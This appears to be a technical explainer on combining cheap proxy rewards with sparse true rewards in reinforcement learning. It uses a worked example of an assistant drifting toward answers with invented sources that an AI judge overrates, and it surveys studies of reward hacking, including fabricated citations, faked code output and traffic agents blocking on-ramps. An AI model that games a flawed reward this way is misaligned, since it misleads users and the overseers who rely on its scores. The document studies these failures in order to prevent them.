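# Combining cheap proxy rewards with sparse true rewards during training

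## Proxy rewards, true rewards and why training uses both

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and a learning algorithm changes the program to make high-scoring behaviour more common. This requires a score for everything the program does, and accurate scores are often expensive. A doctor can judge whether an answer to a medical question is right, but can't judge a million answers. An engineer can test a flight controller on a real aircraft, but only on a few flights. Trainers therefore use cheaper scores from a simulator, a formula or another AI model, which tend to be wrong repeatedly on the same kinds of cases.

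The *true reward*, written $r$, is the score that the trainer wants to maximise. It is hard to obtain, so the learner seldom observes it, and each observation is called a *true label*. A *proxy reward*, written $p$, is easy to obtain and available for every action, but it differs systematically from the true reward. Training uses both because most actions have no true label and would be wasted if the learner trained on $r$ alone, while training on $p$ alone would teach it the proxy's errors along with what the proxy gets right.

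### How a policy learns from a score

A *policy* is the rule by which the learner chooses its actions, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that reads the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*, though later rewards often count for somewhat less. Language models usually have a simpler setup, in which an episode consists of a prompt and the model's answer, and the return is the single reward the answer earns.

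Training searches for the network parameters $\theta$ that give the highest expected return, $J(\theta)$. *Policy gradient* methods do this by estimating, from samples, the direction in which a small change of the parameters would raise the return fastest. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the basic version, REINFORCE, as a loss to minimise. As a quantity to maximise, its gradient is

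$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\big]$$

Here $y$ is an answer that the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces, $R(y)$ is its reward, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is the direction that makes this answer more probable. The formula averages these directions over sampled answers, weighting each by its answer's reward. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the average unchanged, so only differences between rewards matter. The algorithm needs a reward for every sampled answer, but it works the same way wherever that reward comes from. Using $r$ as the reward trains the policy to increase true reward, while using $p$ trains it to increase proxy reward.

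### Learning a reward from comparisons

People find it hard to say whether an answer deserves 0.7 or 0.8, and much easier to say which of two answers is better. A *preference label* records such a choice. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects choices to rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

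The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 0.7 wins 67% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle.

A *reward model* is a network that learns to predict rewards or preferences. To fit one, the trainer collects pairs in which a person preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$ and adjusts the network to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) applied this to large neural networks, with people comparing pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. A fitted reward model can score any behaviour with very little compute, but its scores are extrapolations when the behaviour is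 unlike anything people compared. A reward model is therefore a proxy too, even when all its training labels are sound.

### Bias and noise

For a given behaviour, the *bias* of the proxy is

$$b = p - r$$

Noise is error that scatters around the right value. Two experts may score the same answer 0.7 and 0.9, and one expert may score it differently on different days. The typical error from noise in an average over $n$ independent labels shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but collecting more scores does not reduce bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* treated human mistakes as noise by including in its reward model a 10% chance that a person picks at random, even when one clip is plainly better.

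Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated data has low noise and high bias. This is a practitioner's summary, not a measurement, and people share prejudices too. If all the experts overvalue confident prose, averaging their labels will not remove the error. The definition of $b$ does not capture this error because it takes the trainer's chosen standard as given.

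The distinction between bias and noise matters because a policy can learn to trigger a bias but not noise. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of language models and automatically computed rewards. Random errors mostly slowed learning, although they could also lower the final accuracy when the training budget was fixed. Wrongful approvals that the policy could learn to provoke made training stall or collapse, sometimes even when they were rare at the start. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) likewise found in controlled experiments that the type of systematic error determined whether training was delayed, got stuck or collapsed.

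### Three kinds of proxy

In robotics and engineering, the proxy is often a coarse simulator, while the true reward comes from the real machine or from a slow, detailed simulation. The simulator can be wrong about what happens after an action as well as about the score. A simulated foot may grip where a real one slips, which changes the rest of the episode. Bias is therefore best defined over whole episodes, as simulated return minus real return. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats a simulator and a reward model as the same kind of object. In its framework, the "reality gap" of robotics corresponds to *reward hacking*, in which a policy gains proxy reward while losing true reward. It proposes choosing the proxy that minimizes the largest gap between true and proxy value across all the policies an agent might adopt.

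A hand-written reward is a formula over things that are easy to measure. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) examines a traffic controller that is rewarded for the average speed of the cars, although its designers care about commute times. Under ordinary driving the two are correlated, since faster traffic means shorter commutes. But a policy can still hack that reward and achieve less true reward than typical human driving does.

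An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person. Its main appeal is its low price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. But AI judges have odd weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that some will approve a response containing only a colon.

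### An assistant with four kinds of answer

In a small numerical example, an assistant's answers to questions fall into four kinds. An AI judge scores every answer. Experts, whose verdict is the true reward, check one answer in 100.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward $r$ | Proxy reward $p$ | Bias $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, correct | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| B: long, correct | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
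| C: long, with invented sources | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.95 | +0.85 |
| D: short, wrong | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 |

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) gives reason to think that the score of 0.95 for C is realistic. An evaluator that does not look sources up cannot tell an invented one from a real one. Naboulsi asked openly available language models 900 questions on case law, science and medicine. The share of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training (the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) to 56.7% after it. A preference model trained only on surface features of citations still favoured the post-trained output 86% of the time, because that output contained more citations. None of the experiments changed the reward during training, so they do not establish whether reward causes fabrication, but they make it plausible that an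 evaluator that does not check sources would reward it.

The proxy looks excellent on the starting policy. The average proxy reward is 0.68, the average true reward is 0.65, and the two have a correlation of 0.89 across the assistant's answers. The average bias is below 0.03 because C, where the bias is very large, accounts for only one answer in a hundred.

Comparisons have the same fault. Under the Bradley-Terry model, experts prefer A to C 67% of the time, while the judge prefers C to A 56% of the time. More comparisons would make both estimates more precise but would not reduce the disagreement.

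A trainer who ignores the proxy has true labels for only about ten answers in a batch of 1,000. True reward varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 0.29, so an average over ten labels has a standard error of 0.09. The largest possible improvement, from 0.65 to the maximum of 0.80, is only 0.15. The policy gradient is averaged over the same ten labels, so it is just as noisy. A thousand labels would cut the standard error to 0.009, but with one answer in 100 checked, the assistant would have to produce 100,000 answers for a single reliable update. The trainer could instead generate fewer answers and have all of them checked, but at Lambert's lowest price that would cost a thousand dollars per update. Experts would also see C, the one place where the proxy is badly wrong, only about once in 10,000 answers, so their labels would provide little information about it.

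A trainer who relies on the proxy reward has a score for every answer and can train quickly. In an idealised version of this training, each step multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by $e^{p}$, where $p$ is its proxy reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

| Step | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
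| 0 | 39% | 1% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 85% | 4% | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 76% | 24% | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 21% | 79% | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.95 | 0.10 |

In the first ten steps, wrong answers of type D all but disappear, and the assistant collects more than four fifths of the possible gain in true reward. After that, C gradually replaces B because the judge gives it 0.05 more reward. C starts out 39 times rarer than B, so it needs about 73 steps to become as common, but nothing in the proxy reward stops its growth. From about step 47, the assistant is worse than it was before training. Its average bias rises from under 0.03 at the start to 0.85 at the end, although the judge has not changed. The average proxy reward rises at every step, so a trainer who watched only that number would see steady improvement.

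Plain policy gradient moves toward the same result more slowly, because a rare answer appears in few samples and so has little effect on the parameters. A short run might stop while B still dominates, before the problem appears.

### Where the question came from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed the problem in informal essays in 2016. He called it semi-supervised reinforcement learning: the agent sees its reward in only a small share of episodes but has to do well in all of them. The episodes with a reward label may be random, or the agent may request labels while trying to make few requests. An ordinary algorithm can skip the unlabelled episodes, but it then learns very slowly. The aim is to learn nearly as fast as if every episode had a label.

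Another of Christiano's posts that year considered training with several scores for the same behaviour, each more accurate but harder to obtain than the last. For a cleaning robot, these could be a camera check for visible dirt, the owner's answer when asked whether the room is clean, and a thorough inspection. The motive was safety, since the most desirable judgements for training a powerful system are those people reach after hours of careful study, and people cannot provide them for everything the system does. Occasional inspections might still be enough to expose a robot that passes the camera check by sweeping dirt under the rug.

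Christiano was also the first author of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons came close to the results of training on the real reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, with more mixed results. Researchers still study the same arrangement. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) limits the number of situations whose rewards the learner may see, and rates each way of choosing them by the return of the resulting policy.

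In the 2017 experiments, the proxy was a reward model trained on the true labels. A trainer who already has a separate proxy has more options, and the choice depends first on which of the proxy's errors a policy would exploit. The most direct method adds the two rewards together, with a weight on the proxy that may shrink as training goes on. With several simulators, the trainer can decide at each step whether the accurate one is worth running. A more cautious approach keeps the true reward as the only target and uses the proxy as a *control variate*, a correlated quantity with a known mean that reduces the noise in an estimate without biasing it. A network can also learn the *correction*, an estimate of $-b$ to add to the proxy. A small set of human labels can similarly help correct a large set of AI-made preference labels. Language model training can also mix checked answers with proxy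 scores. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), for instance, obtains the correct answer for a limited number of prompts and derives makeshift labels for the rest from the model's own responses. All of these methods work poorly where there are no true labels, as may happen with C. The trainer can then hold the policy close to a *reference policy*, often the one from before training, or keep collecting true labels for the policy's current behavior.

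## Which errors in a proxy reward do harm

To find out whether a proxy is good enough, a trainer will usually compare it with true labels on the answers the policy gives now, and sum up the comparison in one number. For the assistant with four kinds of answer, the average bias is

$$0.40(-0.10) + 0.39(0.10) + 0.01(0.85) + 0.20(0.10) = 0.0275$$

The errors on A and B cancel almost exactly, and C adds less than 0.01. The correlation between proxy and true reward is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

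$$\frac{0.0654}{0.285 \times 0.257} = 0.89$$

About four fifths of that covariance comes from D, the short wrong answers, which both the experts and the judge score low. So the 0.89 mostly reflects the judge's ability to identify short wrong answers. C reduces the covariance by only 2%.

Both figures are averages over the starting policy, and training changes the policy. In the idealised training run, the correlation drops to −0.18 by step 10 and to almost −1 by step 50, when nearly every answer is B or C and the worse of the two has the higher score. At step 10 the assistant is still close to its best, so the trainer could catch the problem in time by measuring the correlation again. But C then makes up only 4% of answers, so a sample of ten answers with true labels would include no C about 70% of the time.

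*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* shows experimentally that a checker with a lower error rate can lead to worse training. Language models learned to add and subtract decimals, while a faulty checker also accepted wrong answers close enough to the right one. The experimenters then halved the accepted range, so that only errors on one side of the right answer passed. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

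### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define hackability as a property of a pair of reward functions. Let $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_p(\pi)$ be the expected true and proxy return of a policy $\pi$. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_p(\pi') > J_p(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_r(\pi') < J_r(\pi)$$

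A single such pair of policies is enough, whether or not any learning algorithm would ever move from one to the other.

Almost every proxy fails this test. If the set contains all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected return. This is because expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so each reward function has its own direction of improvement in the space of these frequencies. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change in policy raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

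Unhackable proxies are easier to find when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Skalse points out in a forum post, also called *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, that restricting the policies to those near a known starting policy does not help. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that their definition of unhackability is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

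*Correlated Proxies* instead ties the definition to a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward function is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. This excludes absurd cases such as $-r$, which is hackable under the older definition although nobody would choose it as a proxy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy, so a mediocre result that at least matches the base policy does not count as hacking.

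The paper tested the definition in five environments. In all of them, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but unrestricted training on the proxy led to a lower true reward than the base policy's. In the traffic simulation, the self-driving cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Average speed rose because the motorway flowed freely, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely, and the true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as the less strict of the two.

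The AI judge in the example is hackable under both definitions because it gives C the highest reward. If C is removed, the two definitions give different results. A policy that answers B 90% of the time and D 10% of the time has more proxy reward than one that always answers A (0.83 against 0.70) but less true reward (0.73 against 0.80), so the judge is still hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Under the base-policy definition there is no hacking, because the policy with the most proxy reward always answers B, and no answer is better than B.

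The base-policy definition seems more useful there, but true reward can fall for many steps before the decline meets that definition. In the idealised run with C, true reward peaks at 0.78 around step 7, but the decline counts as hacking only from step 47.

### False positives and false negatives

Some errors have no effect on what a policy learns. If the judge added 0.30 to the true reward of every answer, its average bias would be eleven times the figure in the example, but training would go exactly as it does on the true reward. This is because only differences between rewards matter. The offset can vary between questions, provided it is the same for all answers to one question. A constant offset can matter for a robot that collects rewards at every moment, because a bonus every second would encourage it to prolong the episode.

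A change of scale is nearly as harmless. Halving every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies but, in the idealised run, doubles the number of steps. Scale matters more when the trainer adds the proxy to another reward or a penalty, because it then determines the proxy's weight.

Errors that change the differences between good and bad behaviour are another matter. A *false positive* overrates bad behaviour and a *false negative* underrates good behaviour. For pass-or-fail rewards, let $f_+$ be the share of bad answers that pass and $f_-$ the share of good answers that fail. If these errors occur at random, the expected proxy reward, as Gupta and Joshi write it, is

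$$\mathbb{E}[p \mid r] = f_+ + (1 - f_+ - f_-)\, r$$

Random mistakes therefore amount, on average, to an offset and a change of scale. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) showed in a mathematical model that the policy improves if the factor $1 - f_+ - f_-$ is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. Training runs on Python programming showed the same switch at zero. Scores also depended on the type of error. Gupta and Joshi report that in these experiments, a factor of 0.3 led to a score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

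An early robotics experiment found a much larger asymmetry. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) trained a robot arm to move its tip to a given point, with a positive reward for coming close enough and a negative one otherwise. In separate runs, they rewarded failures as successes (false positives) or successes as failures (false negatives) with a fixed probability. The arm still learned the task at a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance dropped sharply as false positives increased. The experiment covered one simple task, with two random seeds per setting.

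Lin and colleagues explain that a false positive draws the arm back to a wrong position, whereas after a false negative it can still earn reward at other correct positions. This explanation fits recurring errors better than the random ones they tested. False positives may do more harm partly because an untrained arm is rarely at its goal. If it is there 1% of the time, a false positive rate of 10% produces about ten false successes for every real one, while a false negative rate of 10% removes only one real success in ten.

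The arithmetic experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* did test recurring errors, with a similar result. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first almost nothing passed. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and after this delay its accuracy rose as usual. Other checkers accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and ended at 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

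The two words led to different results because answers with "Certainly" mostly contained sound reasoning, while in answers with "python" the models wrote code that nobody ran and made up its output. The paper measures this with the *conditional advantage*, which is the average true reward of answers containing the trigger minus the average true reward of all answers. Triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse when they were frequent, but rare ones tended to die out before they did damage.

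Recurring false positives can do little harm if the policy doesn't learn to produce more of them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks, rewarding them either with the original tests, about three per task, or with roughly a hundred newer ones. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and about half of the programs they wrongly rewarded had real bugs. Yet after 400 steps, the two groups' scores on new tasks differed by only 0.20 points. False positives were as common at the start of training as at the end, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. The results might differ with larger models or longer training.

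### Harmless and helpful errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out from the mathematics of policy gradient which errors affect learning. In the simplest version of their model there is one prompt and a finite set of answers. Each answer $y$ has its own adjustable number $\theta_y$, and its probability $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. With exact gradients and very small steps, these numbers change at the rate

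$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(p(y) - \bar p\big)$$

where $\bar p$ is the policy's current average proxy reward. An answer gains ground if its score is above average, but it gains slowly if it is rare. Five classes of error follow.

| Error in the proxy | Condition | Effect on true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong score below the starting average | The answer is not one of the best | Usually harmless |
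| Wrong score for a rare answer | Low starting probability | Harmless for a limited time |
| Low score for a mediocre answer | It starts out more probable than the best answer | Can speed up learning |
| Bad answer scored above the best | None | Can cause reward hacking |
| Bad answer scored above average but below the best | It starts out more probable than the best answer | Can slow learning |

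Errors among low scores do little harm because the average proxy reward never falls in this model. An answer that starts below the average stays below it and loses probability, whether its score should have been 0.1 or 0.2.

For rare answers, the proof compares training on the proxy with training on the true reward when the two differ only on a set of answers $Z$. The two policies' probabilities for any group of answers differ by at most $\epsilon$ up to time $T$ if

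$$\pi_0(Z) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

Here $\pi_0(Z)$ is the starting probability of the set, and $\Delta$ is the largest error within it. $B$ is the maximum length of the vectors that describe the answers, and equals 1 in the simplest version. Because of the exponential, the guarantee soon becomes too weak to be useful as training continues.

Most surprisingly, some errors in a proxy reward help training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and is very rare, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and is common, and all others have −1. Training on the true reward first favours the mediocre answer, because its high probability outweighs its smaller advantage. As the mediocre answer becomes more common, the best answer becomes even rarer. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the reward hardly varies, so the policy has little to learn from and progress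 stalls. A proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1 avoids this stall. Shang and colleagues tested this case and saw the stall, which lasted longer when the best answer started out rarer. Lowering the mediocre answer's score removed it.

They also prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If the best answer has starting probability $q$, training takes a time of at least order $q^{-14/13}$ on the true reward and at most order $q^{-1}$ on the faulty proxy. The ratio of these bounds grows slowly, as $q^{-1/13}$. The theorem's conditions are also extreme. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the mediocre answer must start above 90% and the best answer below about one in a million, though the effect may not require these conditions. The result also depends on how the answers are related. Giving credit to the mediocre answer can help if learning it makes the best answer more likely, as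 it might when the two share most of their reasoning.

The same mechanism explains the last class in the table, in which a common bad answer with a fairly good score holds the policy back. Shang and colleagues looked for this effect in the language model Qwen3-1.7B, using prompts with two formatting rules. One reward gave half a point for each rule the answer followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one rule was much easier at the start, partial credit could leave the model following only the easier rule, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. When the rules were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Exceptions included cases where partial credit taught both rules quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

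A second application is choosing a reward model. The usual measure is *ranking accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which the better answer gets the higher score. Shang and colleagues propose a version that ignores a mistake if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ranking accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

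Neither measure would reveal a problem with the AI judge in the example. The judge correctly ranks 95% of pairs made up of one good and one bad answer from the starting policy. The revised measure is also 95%, because it can only disregard mistakes and gives no extra weight to a rare one that could become important.

### The classes applied to answers A to D

D fits the first class. Its score of 0.20 is far below the starting average of 0.68, so an error of 0.10 makes no practical difference. Underrating A, one of the best answers, could do harm, but B is just as good and has a higher score. Overrating B even helps. If the judge gave B its true reward of 0.80, C would draw level with B after about 24 steps of the idealised run, instead of 73.

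Two opposite predictions apply to C. It is a bad answer with the top score, which can cause reward hacking, but it is also rare, which should make the error harmless for a while. In a numerical solution of Shang and colleagues' equation for the four answers, B passes 90% at about time 35. By time 90, C has fallen from 1% to 0.2% and the average true reward is 0.79. C overtakes B only after more than a million units of time. The policy stalls at B for the same reason that it stalls at a mediocre answer, and here the stall protects the true reward. The formal guarantee for rare answers covers a far shorter period. Even if C were the judge's only error and $\epsilon$ were 0.1, the guarantee would expire at time 0.3.

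The idealised run gives such a different result because an answer's rarity does not slow its growth there. The same error therefore ruins one learner within a hundred steps and has almost no effect on another. Real language model training matches neither exactly. Many algorithms rescale rewards within each group of answers, which magnifies small differences such as the 0.05 between B and C. The network also uses the same parameters for every question, so training that leads it to invent sources on one topic can make it do so on others.

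## Adding a dense proxy to a sparse true reward: weights and schedules

The simplest way to use both rewards is to add them and train the policy on

$$R = r + w\,p$$

where the weight $w$ sets how much the proxy counts. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise this sum, so the trainer only has to choose $w$. In the example, the sum ranks C (long answers with invented sources) above B (long, correct answers) when $0.10 + 0.95w > 0.80 + 0.90w$, that is, when

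$$w > \frac{0.80 - 0.10}{0.95 - 0.90} = 14$$

If experts checked every answer, the trainer could give the AI judge ten times the experts' weight and B would still win. The judge can have this much weight because it scores C only 0.05 higher than B, even though it greatly overrates C.

The experts check only one answer in 100, however, and it is easy to write a training program that counts a missing true reward as zero. If $q$ is the share of answers checked, the expected reward is then $q\,r + w\,p$, and the threshold falls to

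$$w > \frac{0.01 \times 0.70}{0.05} = 0.14$$

With $w = 1$, B now earns 0.908 on average and C earns 0.951. In the idealised training run, C catches up with B after about 85 steps, compared with 73 when the trainer uses no true labels.

Dividing each observed true reward by the sampling rate repairs this. Let $z$ be 1 if the experts check an answer and 0 otherwise:

$$R = \frac{z}{q}\,r + w\,p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = r + w\,p$$

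The threshold is 14 again, provided that the experts' sample is random, but the reward is noisier. The true part of B's reward is now 80 for one answer in 100 and zero for the rest, which gives it a standard deviation of 8. Over a batch of 1,000 answers, the estimate of average true reward has a standard error of 0.22, compared with 0.09 for a plain average of the ten labels. Subtracting 0.65, roughly the average true reward, from each label before dividing reduces the error to 0.09 without changing the expected differences between answers.

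Even then, the penalty for C is rare and large. A batch from the starting policy contains about ten answers of type C. In nine batches out of ten, the experts check none of them, so C receives only the judge's high score. When they do check one, the true part of its reward is −55. The rewards average to the correct value only over many batches. A weighted sum doesn't reduce this noise or the proxy's bias, though a control variate can reduce the noise and a learned correction can reduce the bias.

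Most experiments on weighted sums come from robotics and games, where a "sparse" reward usually means one that is nearly always the same, rather than one that is missing for most episodes. For example, a simulator automatically records whether the robot opened the cabinet in every episode, but the robot rarely succeeds. The threshold of 14 applies to this case, and the threshold of 0.14 applies when missing labels are counted as zero.

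### Potential-based shaping

Adding an extra reward to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a failure from 1998. A simulated cyclist earned extra reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting that reward on every lap. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of extra reward that prevents this.

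Their method assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the *potential*, to every situation or *state* $s$. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ earns the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

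Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the discounted shaping rewards over $T$ steps sum to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. In a task that never ends, the first term goes to zero as $T$ grows, provided $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount without changing their ranking. Suppose the cyclist's potential is minus the distance to the goal and $\gamma$ is 1. Each metre towards the goal then adds 1 to the reward, each metre away subtracts 1, and a full circle adds nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other extra reward of this kind is guaranteed to preserve the best policies, apart from rescaling the original reward.

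An AI judge's score does not have this form. When an episode consists of a prompt and one answer, the potential is zero after the answer, so the extra reward is $-\Phi(\text{prompt})$ for every answer. But the judge gives B 0.90 and C 0.95 for the same prompt. Setting the final potential equal to the judge's score would violate the end condition and bring back the weighted sum.

The judge could instead score unfinished drafts, and the trainer could use those scores as potentials. The policy would earn reward whenever a sentence raised the draft's score, and lose the accumulated reward when the answer ended. This might help the policy learn which sentences mattered, but the judge's scores would not affect which finished answer earns the most reward. The policy would still have to learn that from the true reward alone, with as few labels as before.

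Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2015. Their method learns a value function from an arbitrary extra reward, called advice, and uses it as a potential that changes during training. As Bahrpeyma recounts, Paniz Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the method can change the best policy, and that the correction needed to prevent this removed much of the method's benefit. Behboudian's group proposed leaving the reward unchanged and applying the advice directly to the choice of actions, then fading it out.

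### Fixed schedules

A proxy may be most useful early on, when the policy almost never earns true reward. Many trainers therefore give it a large weight at first and reduce that weight over time. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022), a learner given a deliberately misleading bonus got stuck when the bonus stayed constant but reached the goal when it decayed.

The usual schedules are simple functions of the training step $t$. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) gives a language model a reward of 1 for each correct answer and adds a bonus of $1 - t/T$, where $T$ is the length of training, if the answer also resembles expert behaviour. Wrong answers get no bonus, so no schedule can make them score higher than right ones. *PhysEDA* (2026), a system for designing electronic circuits, uses half a cosine wave to lower the weight from 1 to 0 over 200 passes of training in one of its tasks. The weight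 changes little in the first quarter and then falls smoothly.

*PhysEDA* applies its weight to a potential-based reward, which raises the question of whether the guarantee survives a changing weight. According to Bahrpeyma, it does if the weight becomes part of the potential:

$$F_k = \gamma\,w_{k+1}\,\Phi(s') - w_k\,\Phi(s)$$

The terms then cancel as before. *PhysEDA* multiplies the whole difference by the current weight, $w_k[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)]$, which leaves a remainder of $\gamma(w_k - w_{k+1})\Phi(s')$ at each step. While the weight is falling, this remainder rewards the policy for staying in states with a high potential. The effect is small if the weight hardly changes during an episode, and it disappears if the weight changes only between episodes, since each episode then has a fixed potential.

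How fast to fade out the proxy reward depends on how good the proxy is, which the trainer may not know. In *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025), simulated robots earned a bonus for imitating an expert. A robot with a very weak expert did best when the bonus decayed quickly, while two other robots did better when it lasted longer. The experimenters chose suitable decay rates because they already knew how well each expert performed.

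Fading the proxy too early can also hurt performance. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) trained language models to answer questions from retrieved documents, with auxiliary rewards for the quality of their reasoning. Of the schedules compared, linear fading did worst, with an average drop of 2.35 points in exact-match accuracy, while fixed weights were fairly stable but not the best. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), a robotics study that moves from a basic reward to the full one, compared instant, linear and cosine transitions on the hypothesis that a sudden change could upset the learner's estimates of future reward.

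Fading has a further drawback when true labels are missing, because only $r$ remains at the end of the schedule and the learner again has only ten labels per batch.

### Whether fading undoes what the proxy taught

Setting the proxy's weight to zero removes it from future updates, but the policy keeps the parameters it learned from earlier ones. Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) make this point in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* about their own method, which gives a game-playing agent a linearly fading bonus for actions common in its best past episodes. They also show that if the bonus never fades and its magnitude is at most $b$ at each step, the best policy with the bonus earns at most $2b/(1-\gamma)$ less true return than the best policy without it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 0.01 per step could reduce the true return by up to 2.

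How quickly the policy recovers depends on the learning algorithm. In the idealised run, the proxy raises C's log-odds against B by 0.05 per step, and the true reward lowers them by 0.70. Switching to the true reward therefore undoes 100 steps of drift in just over seven steps. If missing labels count as zero, the true reward lowers the log-odds by only 0.007 per step. Suppose that, in this case, the proxy's weight falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 400 steps. C makes up 97% of answers when the weight reaches 0, and B needs about 510 more steps to become as common as C. If the trainer had divided the labels by the sampling rate, C's log-odds would have fallen from the first step.

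Policy gradient recovers more slowly than the idealised run, because rare answers have little effect on it. If proxy training has pushed B's probability down to 0.2%, the idealised run needs nine steps of true reward to bring B level with C. Under Shang and colleagues' equation for exact policy gradient, the same recovery takes about 410 units of time, and roughly ten times as long for each further tenfold drop in B's probability.

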